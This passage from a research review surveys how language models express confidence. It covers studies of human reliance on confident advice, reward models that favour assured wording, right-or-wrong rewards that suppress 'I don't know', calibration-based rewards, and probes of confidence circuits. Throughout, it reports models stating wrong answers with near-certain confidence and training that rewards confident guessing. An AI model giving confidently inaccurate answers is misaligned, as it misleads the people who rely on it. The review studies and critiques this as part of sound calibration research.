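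The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) with helpful labels and by 2 points (0 to 4) with reversed labels. The researchers call the second group "miscalibrated", but its labels inverted confidence, which is much worse than ordinary overconfidence. People gave up correct answers for wrong advice that sounded sure, and they rejected correct advice that sounded unsure.

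Participants also rated how useful they found the advice on a four-point scale. The ratings averaged 2.48 for high confidence, 2.24 for medium and 1.87 for low. Whether the label matched the truth made far less difference, with averages of 2.21 for helpful labels and 2.09 for reversed ones. If raters judge chatbot answers in the same way, they will reward confidence about five times as strongly as they reward a match between confidence and truth.

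The study's limits affect the size of these differences more than their direction. The helpful and reversed labels appeared on different puzzles, and everyone saw them in the same order, so some of the gap in accuracy may come from the puzzles. Logic puzzles also differ from medical or legal questions, where a client may have no first answer to fall back on.

### When exaggerated confidence helps

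In an apparent counterexample, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that people sometimes made better decisions when the advice overstated its confidence. Participants answered two-choice questions, such as which of two periods a painting came from, by moving a slider. They then saw the advice on the same slider and could adjust their answer. The advice was really the average response of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

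People changed their answers only about half the time, even though the advice was more accurate than they were. On the painting questions, the advice was 90% accurate and participants alone were 64% accurate. The researchers built a statistical model of how people respond to advice and used it to find the exaggeration that would make final answers most accurate. In a follow-up with British participants, the exaggerated advice improved final accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on recognising cities, compared with the original advice. The gains were largest where the advice was most accurate.

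These findings conflict less with those of Fregosi and colleagues than they seem to, because the two studies distorted confidence differently. In both, the advice was more accurate than the participants, since people solved only about 26% of the logic puzzles unaided in a pilot. Vodrahalli and colleagues raised confidence without changing the recommended answers or their ranking by confidence, so AUROC stayed the same, whereas Fregosi and colleagues reversed the ranking. Overstated confidence can therefore help people who ignore good advice too often, provided that correct advice still tends to come with higher confidence than incorrect advice.

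The benefit also depends on users not learning from experience. Participants in the 2022 experiment never found out which answers were right. Zhou and colleagues gave people this feedback over 50 questions. Five confident errors among the first 20 lowered people's scores, which stayed lower after the advice became reliable again, though this group had only about 25 people. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts or repeated use, and they warn that the method can mislead users and is not suitable for practical use.

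### "The Polite Liar"

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, draws a much larger conclusion from raters' preference for assured answers. The paper argues that RLHF rewards fluency, helpfulness and good manners but not truth, and so produces assistants that assert things without regard to whether they are true. DeVilling takes the idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished the liar, who must keep track of the truth to hide it, from the bullshitter, to whom the truth is irrelevant. DeVilling locates this indifference in the reward, so the argument does not depend on models having intentions. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot stated the exact time in Tokyo without access to a clock, then withdrew the answer as soon as the user questioned it.

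The measured bias supports part of DeVilling's argument, since reward models do score assured wording higher whether or not the answer is right. But the claim that "truth carries no gradient", meaning that a true answer earns no more reward than a false one, is incorrect for current reward models. On grade-school maths, the four recent models in the study by Fein and colleagues scored a right solution above a wrong one in 75% to 85% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Correctness raises the score, but so does an assured tone, and a hedge is often enough to make a right answer score below a wrong one.

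DeVilling claims that confident fabrication is a structural consequence of RLHF. For this to be true, assistants must also pick up the reward model's bias, and the rest of post-training must not cancel it. Assistants picked up the bias in one of the experiments above but not in another. During post-training, developers also reward answers that a program can check, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a post-trained assistant, declined to answer more than half of the SimpleQA questions. DeVilling describes the paper as conceptual and offers no new measurements, so it cannot show that either condition holds.

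Another of its points, which doesn't depend on any claim about training, is that a model's probabilities can be perfectly calibrated while its wording conveys none of the uncertainty, as in the birthday example. DeVilling concludes that developers should train the wording as well as the probabilities, so that an assistant's answers show users how uncertain they are.

A reward that ignored truth completely would treat correct answers and errors alike, so training on it should produce an assistant that sounds equally sure of both, rather than surer of its errors.

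## Training on right-or-wrong rewards, and a reward that also scores confidence

Developers also train models with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right. A program compares the answer with a known solution and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it is the standard way to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. It has made models much better at maths and programming. But a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-grounded answer, and "I don't know" gets the same reward as a mistake. Accuracy tests have the same fault, but this reward changes the model directly.

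### How the reward discourages "I don't know"

In a common version of this training, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers each question several times. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average and makes above-average attempts more likely. Suppose the model replies "I don't know" six times out of eight, guesses wrongly once and guesses correctly once. The average reward is 1/8, and only the correct guess is above it, so training makes that guess more likely and "I don't know" less likely. If both guesses had been wrong, all eight attempts would have received 0 and training would have changed nothing. Training therefore makes abstaining less likely whenever a guess is correct, and never makes it more likely.

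Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *TruthRL* that Llama-3.1-8B's abstentions quickly fell to nearly zero under a right-or-wrong reward. *KARL* (2026) reports that such rewards made the same model more accurate but that they "entirely suppress abstention".

Training on right-or-wrong rewards also makes models less likely to decline questions that have no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 maths contest problems, then gave them problems that were impossible to solve. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one such set before the training and 8% afterwards. In one example, someone writes consecutive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the model has to identify it from the average of the rest. The problem no longer specifies where the integers start, so many answers fit. A model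 with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the same set. It also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after ordinary training. Accuracy fell moderately, from 90% to 85% on grade-school maths and from 57% to 50% on a set of contest problems. However, all the answerable questions were about maths, so the 99% could be partly due to the model declining factual questions in general.

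*AbstentionBench* (2025) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary assistants they were built on, and found that reasoning training raised accuracy but made abstention worse. Letting one model reason for longer had the same two effects. DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 both learned by imitating other models' written reasoning, not directly from a right-or-wrong reward, so the comparison provides little evidence about the reward itself. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also traces poor abstention to reasoning training, and adds that models reason for at least as long about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones.

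### A reward for stating the right confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a paper presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, made the reward depend on confidence as well. Under their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. It then earns

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared gap is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

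If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The model therefore does best by stating its actual chance of being right, which earns p² on average. These are the rewards for an answer with a 60% chance:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
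|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

A right-or-wrong reward would average 0.6 in every row, so it wouldn't train the model to state one confidence rather than another. The reward in PPO-C, the correction for human-preference training described earlier, does depend on stated confidence, but it is always highest at 0% or 100%. The reward shown here is highest at 60% because of its squared term.

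Since p² rises with p, the model also earns more reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties. Their theorem identifies the behaviour that earns the most reward, but it doesn't show that training will produce that behaviour or that the behaviour will carry over to new kinds of question. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, a news article from the researchers' university, goes further than the theorem and describes the proof as a guarantee of accurate, well-calibrated models.

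Both parts of the reward are necessary. A model rewarded only with −(q − c)² can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy and its calibration error both fell to zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a similar collapse. A plain Brier reward left one model with an accuracy of 0.55%, a calibration error under 1 point and an AUROC of 0.96. Those confidence scores are excellent by the usual measures, but the model was useless as an advisor because almost all its answers were wrong. Three other rewards based on the Brier score kept accuracy above 62%.

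The logarithmic rule, another standard way to score forecasts, sets no limit on the penalty for a confident error. If it replaces the Brier score in the reward, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has a higher expected reward than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues tested this on a game of predicting which of five outcomes would come next, given a few earlier draws. The model trained with the logarithmic rule gave an invalid answer at 0% confidence nearly every time, while the one trained with the Brier score predicted correctly 34% of the time. On ordinary factual questions, the logarithmic version was only slightly worse. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) also uses the logarithmic rule but, according to Damani and colleagues, caps the penalty.

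### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with no post-training, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two different paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the necessary ones for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest. The researchers trained a second copy on the same questions with the right-or-wrong reward, then tested both copies on complete HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, common sense, science and maths.

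| Tested on | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 |
| Six unfamiliar sets | None | 53.3% | 40 points | 0.54 |
| Six unfamiliar sets | Right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| Six unfamiliar sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |

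RLCR barely reduced accuracy. Unlike the corrections to human-preference training, it usually improved AUROC as well as calibration. The gain was largest when evidence was missing. On held-out questions with the same mixture of complete and incomplete evidence as the training set, AUROC was 0.80 with RLCR and 0.50 with the ordinary reward.

The model trained on the right-or-wrong reward stated 90–100% confidence in nearly every answer, so its confidence was flat rather than inverted. The closest result to an inversion came from a copy trained on maths, which had an AUROC of 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.49) on one set of maths problems.

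The table only partly supports MIT EECS's claims that the right-or-wrong reward causes the overconfidence and that ordinary training made calibration worse. The model was already badly overconfident before any reinforcement learning, with an AUROC close to chance. On HotpotQA, ordinary training reduced calibration error because accuracy rose. The error grew only on the unfamiliar sets, by 6 points, where accuracy hardly changed.

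The comparison also favours RLCR because the ordinary model had never practised stating its confidence. The researchers had to prompt it for a number by adding a sentence after its answer. Asking it to analyse its uncertainty first lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points, which suggests that the lack of practice mattered more than the lack of reflection. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the ordinary model's responses were right, did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 7 points and an AUROC of 0.66. It did much worse on the unfamiliar sets, where its AUROC was 0.58.

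### The "up to 90 percent" figure

According to MIT EECS, RLCR reduced calibration error "by up to 90 percent", both on familiar tasks and on entirely new ones. The article does not name the test, but the figure fits HotpotQA, where the error fell from 37 to 3 points, or about 92%. On the unfamiliar sets, the average reduction was 54%, and the largest was 84%, on trivia questions. In a second experiment, with training on maths problems, the average reduction was 62% on maths and 49% elsewhere.

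Results also varied widely between the unfamiliar sets, which the averages don't show. On SimpleQA, the RLCR model was right 12% of the time and had a calibration error of 34 points. That is far better than the ordinary model's 88 points, which means practically 100% confidence in every answer, but anyone relying on the RLCR model's stated confidence would still be badly misled. On CommonsenseQA, the ordinary model had the lower error, 9 points against 30, because its constant high confidence was close to its 91% accuracy, whereas RLCR made the model underconfident. RLCR still had the better AUROC on that test, 0.73 against 0.50.

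RLCR also helped less with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. The model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 36 points with the ordinary reward and 23 with RLCR, and its AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.58. Ordinary training had barely affected this model's calibration.

### Paying for abstention

A simpler remedy is to pay 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. With this reward, an abstention beats a wrong guess in the same group of attempts, so training can make it more common. Wei and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, compared it with a right-or-wrong reward on four sets of factual questions. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B:

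| Retrieved documents | Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| No | Abstention reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Abstention reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without retrieved documents, the right-or-wrong reward increased both right answers and errors, because the model stopped abstaining. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the abstention reward lowered the error rate by 42.8 points and the rate of right answers by 5.7 points. The share of the model's answers that were right rose from 37% to 60%. The trade-off was less favourable with documents, but the model still avoided nearly four errors for every right answer it lost.

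This reward's weakness is its single built-in confidence threshold. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, which may suit a quiz but not a question about drug doses. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each size of penalty. A single model that states its calibrated confidence can serve different thresholds, since a doctor could ignore answers below 95% and a student could accept anything above 60%.

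*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed laboratory and two universities, describes rewards closer to RLCR. A version of Qwen3-4B was trained on maths with scoring rules that, like the Brier score, give the highest reward on average for stating the true probability that an answer is right. On SimpleQA, its calibration error was about the same as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two much larger models that answered far more of the questions correctly. This suggests that a model can learn calibration without learning more facts. However, calibration error alone does not show that the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

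### Errors that training may not reach

A model can learn to state suitable confidence scores without learning to detect its mistakes. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. The predictions followed accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but in other subjects they followed how consistently the model chose the same option. Like the consistency check in the four-model experiment, these predictions would miss an error that the model repeats every time. Yax and colleagues did not test RLCR, but this pattern could explain why its gains shrink on unfamiliar questions.

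All of these rewards also require an answer that a program or another model can mark. Even short factual answers can be hard to mark correctly. One HotpotQA question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model was given eight paragraphs that listed his films but not his nationality, and it answered "French" with 40% confidence. The researchers marked these answers by exact match, so "French" would count as wrong. The model therefore learns to estimate its chance of satisfying the checker, which can differ from its chance of being right. For maths, Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers, partly because marking errors can make training unstable.

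Much advice has no reference answer. A checker can grade an answer about a lawsuit's filing deadline, but not a recommendation to settle the suit. Developers could train a model to report its confidence accurately on checkable questions and hope that the accuracy carries over to other advice, but the experiments above tested only questions that had reference answers or were deliberately unanswerable.

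It is unclear whether any developer of a leading model uses such a reward in a released product. The Meta and ByteDance researchers tested theirs on small open models. GPT-5-mini often abstains, which suggests that OpenAI discouraged guessing, but it could have done so with a reward, with example conversations or in some other way.

A calibrated confidence number also would not necessarily change how an answer sounds. RLCR has the model write its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence in separate fields, and the reward does not score the wording of any of them. Asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the RLCR model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence, and the ordinary model answered "Laurence C. Smith" with 100%. The winner was Annick Bricaud. The RLCR model's low confidence was a useful warning, and its analysis noted that Schiedek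 was not a well-known oceanographer. But the analysis also asserted that the society's website did not name the winner, which the model had no way to check. If a chatbot displayed only the answer field, its user would see "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with no sign of doubt.

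## Where stated confidence is produced inside the model

When a model states 95% confidence in a wrong answer, it may have no information that the answer is doubtful, or it may have that information but the number may not reflect it. In the first case the model needs better evidence, and in the second it needs a better way of reporting what it already has.

Researchers can investigate where an open model produces its stated confidence by reading its activations, the numbers that a network passes from layer to layer as it processes text. They often use a probe, a simple formula fitted to predict something from the activations, such as whether an answer is right. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

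### What probes find

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, and these ratings had an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Probes of the model's internal activations reached 0.62 to 0.84, depending on which layer and word they read.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found a similar gap in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction in the activations tracked how often the model got a question right over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. A different direction, almost perpendicular to the first, tracked its stated confidence. Miao and Ungar call this "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". They then used a probe's estimate of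 the model's accuracy to decide how far to push each stated confidence up or down. On maths problems, this cut calibration error from 15 to 4 points in Llama, 35 to 3 in Mistral and 36 to 11 in Qwen.

Their probe read the activations before the model began to answer, so it can detect that the model tends to fail on a question, but not that a particular answer is wrong. As with the pooled scores in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, much of its success may come from picking out hard questions.

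Miao and Ungar also found that when a prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution, the direction for high confidence in the model's activations pointed away from the direction for accuracy (a cosine of −0.63, where −1 means exactly opposite). They suggest that reasoning interferes with the rating, but written reasoning cannot be the cause because the prompt told the model to give its rating first. The result concerns these directions, so it does not show that wrong answers received higher ratings.

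### When the model forms its rating

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team found that Gemma 3 27B forms its confidence as it generates the answer, before anyone asks for a rating. The model stores this confidence information at the line break just after the answer and retrieves it when it writes the rating.

The team copied the activations at that line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. Preventing the model from attending to the question and answer while it wrote the rating had no more effect than a control intervention.

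The stored information also includes more than how fluently the model wrote the answer. Six measures based on word probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the activations at one layer explained 38%. This counts against Mason and Anand's suggestion that stated confidence follows fluency, at least for Gemma.

### The components that raise the score

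In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that raise its stated confidence. They used two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

For each wrong answer, the researchers made a copy of the conversation with the correct answer in its place. They measured the model's preference for high ratings as the average score it gave to six numbers between 70 and 99, minus the average for six numbers between 0 and 30. They kept the cases in which the substitution sharply lowered this preference, and estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the change.

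Most of the effect came from a few components in the middle and later layers. In Qwen these were mainly MLP blocks, which transform the information at one position in the text. Llama also relied on two attention heads, which move information between positions. Eight of Qwen's top ten components were the same on all three question sets. Removing 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings in the two models.

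Zhao and colleagues tested what these components respond to by replacing Qwen's wrong answers with four kinds of substitute. In one case, Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation.

| Substitute answer | Example | Average change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | Politician | −8.5 |
| True answer in other words | Political leader | −8.2 |
| Plausible false answer | Priest | −7.7 |
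| Unrelated answer of similar length | Board game | −8.7 |

The preference was about 10 with the model's own answer in place, so every substitute removed most of it. A circuit that tracked truth, or even plausibility, should have responded differently to "politician" and "board game". Zhao and colleagues conclude that "the model is confident in what it said, not in what is true". The rating is high because the model chose the answer, and it drops when any other answer is substituted, right or wrong.

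This conclusion fits the circuit better than it fits the whole model. The researchers had selected cases in which the truth lowered confidence, so the first row of the table had to be negative. False answers lowered confidence about as much, which is more informative because the selection did not guarantee it. In other cases, which the researchers excluded from the main search, inserting the truth *raised* confidence through a separate circuit that shared none of its top ten components with the first. The network therefore also has parts that can respond to a true answer.

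### Adjusting ten components

Zhao and colleagues then changed the top ten components while the model wrote its rating, and tested the effect on all the questions, including those the model had answered correctly. One method overwrites each component's output with a fixed average. The other, steering, subtracts part of the difference between the output for the model's wrong answer and the output for the true one. These are the calibration errors, in points:

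| Model | Questions | Unchanged | Overwritten | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 49 | 30 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NQOpen | 55 | 37 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 28 | 26 | 19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 57 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NQOpen | 51 | 25 | 9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PopQA | 65 | 16 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NQOpen | 63 | 62 | 11 |

These are large improvements, and they confirm that the components influence the rating. But the last column shows the best result from several steering strengths tested on the same questions, so it overstates the benefit of steering. Platt scaling, a standard formula for making stated numbers better calibrated, also did better than steering in all four comparisons, with errors of 1 to 4 points against 2 to 10. It needs only a set of marked answers and no access to the network.

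Some of the improvement may also come simply from lowering every rating. For Llama on PopQA, the steering strength with the lowest calibration error had a worse Brier score than a slightly weaker one (0.161 against 0.146, where lower is better). The Brier score also depends on how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, so the stronger correction probably erased some useful differences between ratings.

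### An answer gets more confidence as the model's own

A chatbot conversation labels each message as the user's or the assistant's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that this label changes a model's confidence in the same answer. The researchers presented each of the four options for multiple-choice questions from MMLU in turn, either as the assistant's earlier reply or inside the user's message. The table shows how much higher confidence was, in percentage points, when the answer appeared as the assistant's.

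| How the researchers measured confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model calls the answer true | 16 | 8 |
| Stated percentage | 18 | 11 |
| Choice from "very low" to "very high" | 27 | 22 |

The bias applied to both right and wrong answers. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would be expected to produce the opposite bias. For the open models, average confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the assistant's answers, although only one option can be right. The totals were lower, between 135% and 243%, when the options came from the user.

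Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the model's answer into a user message before asking for a rating. This improved calibration, but three of every four options were wrong, so the test favours anything that lowers confidence. They also changed the wording from "your answer" to "the answer", which could account for some of the difference.

The label does not fully explain Zhao and colleagues' results, because the model's confidence in the substitute answers fell sharply even though they also appeared as its own replies. A model's rating therefore seems to depend both on whose answer it appears to be and on whether the model would have chosen it, and neither is good evidence that the answer is true.

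### Numbers and hedges can come apart

All of these studies concern confidence ratings, not tone. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) compared the two in Qwen3-4B, using puzzles about hidden objects. In one puzzle, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box but not the white one, so it may or may not be in the blue one. On puzzles like this, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of its ordinary sentences, in 27% of cases when it could reply "I don't know", and in 80% of its ratings on a five-point scale.

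The ratings may look worse than they are, because the model rated its confidence without first giving an answer. A 5 could mean it was certain the puzzle had no solution.

The researchers traced words such as "might" to a small group of features, patterns of activity that push the model towards expressing doubt. When these features were weak, the model defaulted to assertive sentences. Strengthening 20 of them corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences and 30 of 82 cases in which the model should have abstained, but only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings. Correcting a sentence's tone can therefore leave the numerical rating almost unchanged, and different circuits may be responsible for inflated ratings and assertive wording.

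### Does internal confidence affect what the model does?

A model that reports its confidence badly could still use that confidence to decide whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form. They first recorded each model's confidence, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. In GPT-4o, confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty did. DeepSeek, Gemma 3 27B and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model showed similar patterns.

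To test for a causal effect, the researchers pushed Gemma's activations towards high or low confidence. The abstention rate was 28.2% without intervention, but fell to 7.0% at the high extreme and rose to 66.5% at the low one. Part of this effect follows from the method. The researchers built the confidence direction from the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so pushing towards high confidence partly means pushing away from abstaining. Stated confidence provides more independent support, because the researchers asked for it before abstention was an option, and it still helped predict abstention in all four models after they accounted for the answer probabilities.

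However, a signal can control behaviour without being accurate. Gemma was right on 53.7% of the questions it answered at the high-confidence extreme and 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme. Moving from high to low confidence avoided about 29 errors per 100 questions but lost about 30 right answers. Gemma's activations just before it answered separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. The researchers therefore attribute its abstentions to internal confidence, not "privileged access to answer correctness".

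### Teaching a model to report what it has

In a preregistered study, Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state more informative confidence levels. The model answered each training question ten times, and the number of correct answers determined the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli planned to keep only questions on which the model's most common answer was correct, so that it would not learn false answers.

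The registered experiment failed, with AUROC falling from 0.55 to 0.51 and accuracy falling by 7.6 percentage points. Nearly all the remaining examples had a target confidence of 95%, so the model had almost no examples of when to express doubt.

In an unregistered follow-up, Cacioli restored the 893 excluded questions, for a total of 2,000. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.77, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.50. The trained model stated only 5% or 95% confidence, about equally often, and was right on 22% of the answers it gave at 5% and 77% of those at 95%. Accuracy again fell by about 7.5 points. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC reached only 0.62.

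Cacioli calls the training signal "self-consistency", but it counts *correct* answers, which requires an answer key. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would be consistent, yet its confidence target would be 5%. The follow-up therefore shows that a small model can learn to report its likely accuracy from marked examples, but it doesn't show that the model's own consistency alone is enough.

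### Missing or unreported?

To some extent, the evidence suggests that small models contain information about their errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. Before training, Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence was almost useless, although probes could predict its errors fairly well. Training on 2,000 examples was enough to bring much of that information into its stated confidence.

Most of this information, however, is also available from the model's output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined output signals into a strong error detector, then added the model's internal activations. This raised AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. A developer may therefore get most of the benefit from output signals such as word probabilities.

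For other errors, the information seems to be missing. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguished wrong answers a model makes up without relevant knowledge from wrong answers based on a false association it learned in training. The model's activations mainly reflected whether it was recalling something, so false associations produced activations much like those for facts, and standard detectors missed them. Hu and colleagues' questions about scientists with similar careers may produce errors of this second kind. Reporting the model's internal doubt more accurately would not help with these errors, because there is little sign of doubt to report.

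A larger model can also fail to detect its errors when asked directly. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B reviewed its own trivia answers and marked 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones as correct. Its activations were a much better predictor than its stated confidence of which errors it would flag. This shows that the model's verdict was largely set before it was asked to check, but not that it had detected the errors it marked as correct.

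Most of the work on circuits uses models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, partly because researchers need access to a model's internals and the search takes a lot of computation. The DeepMind studies use larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, but they trace how confidence forms and what it affects, not which components inflate it. The evidence here on GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o comes only from their outputs.

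The gap between stated confidence and word probabilities, as predictors of correct answers, may shrink as models get larger. On trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 in Gemma 3 27B, about the same as the 0.76 for its word probabilities. In the 4-billion-parameter version, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.70 for a measure based on the probabilities of the first word. The two studies used different prompts, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, if a small model fails to express its internal confidence accurately, that is weak evidence that a much larger model fails in the same way.

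## Retrieved documents that do not contain the answer

Another remedy for errors that leave little trace of doubt inside the model is to retrieve documents for it to answer from. This helps a great deal when the documents contain the answer. When they don't, the model may abstain, rely on what it learned in training, or build a wrong answer from the retrieved documents. Experiments have found all three, depending on the model, the instructions and the kind of passage. Few of these experiments measured whether the model also became more confident.

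### Where a retrieval system can lose the answer

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers questions from a long drug handbook, and a customer asks for the maximum daily dose of a drug for someone with kidney disease. The right passage can go missing at any of five steps.

The software first splits the handbook into short passages. If a cut separates a dose table from its headings, a passage may contain the right number without showing which drug or patient it applies to. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, kept sentences and tables whole where possible when they prepared web pages, and repeated the column headings whenever they divided a table.

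The next step is to build an index. A small language model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. No later step can recover a fact that is absent from the indexed documents. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) included a question about how many escalators the Burj Khalifa has, but no passage in the index gave the number. Such gaps can be common. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) checked 3,444 facts that link a drug to a disease. In 77.5% of cases, neither the drug's Wikipedia article nor a set of research abstracts named the exact disease.

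When the customer asks the question, the software embeds that too and searches for the closest passages. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

where q and d are the lists for the question and the passage. It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The search can still miss. Fasolino's model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team when it had no passages, but replied "Not enough information" when it had the ones the search returned. Some systems add a keyword search, which Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, weighted equally with the embeddings.

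The software then ranks the passages by relevance and gives the model only the top few, three in Fasolino's system and five in Setiawan's. If the passage with the right dose ranks sixth, the model doesn't receive it. Because the ranking doesn't measure accuracy, a passage with an outdated dose can also rank above one with the current dose.

Last, the model reads the passages and writes an answer. It can overlook the right passage or combine two facts wrongly. Chatbots that search the live web follow broadly the same steps.

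### How "Sufficient Context" separates search errors from model errors

An error count alone does not show whether the search or the model caused the wrong answers. Joren and colleagues therefore checked whether the passages retrieved for each question were enough to answer it. They counted passages as sufficient if some answer was plausible given the information in them.

For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the passage "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. A passage that gives the wrong birthplace for a person is still sufficient for a question about where that person was born, because sufficiency does not require the answer to be true. A system can therefore label passages as sufficient without already having the right answer, but sufficient passages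 can mislead.

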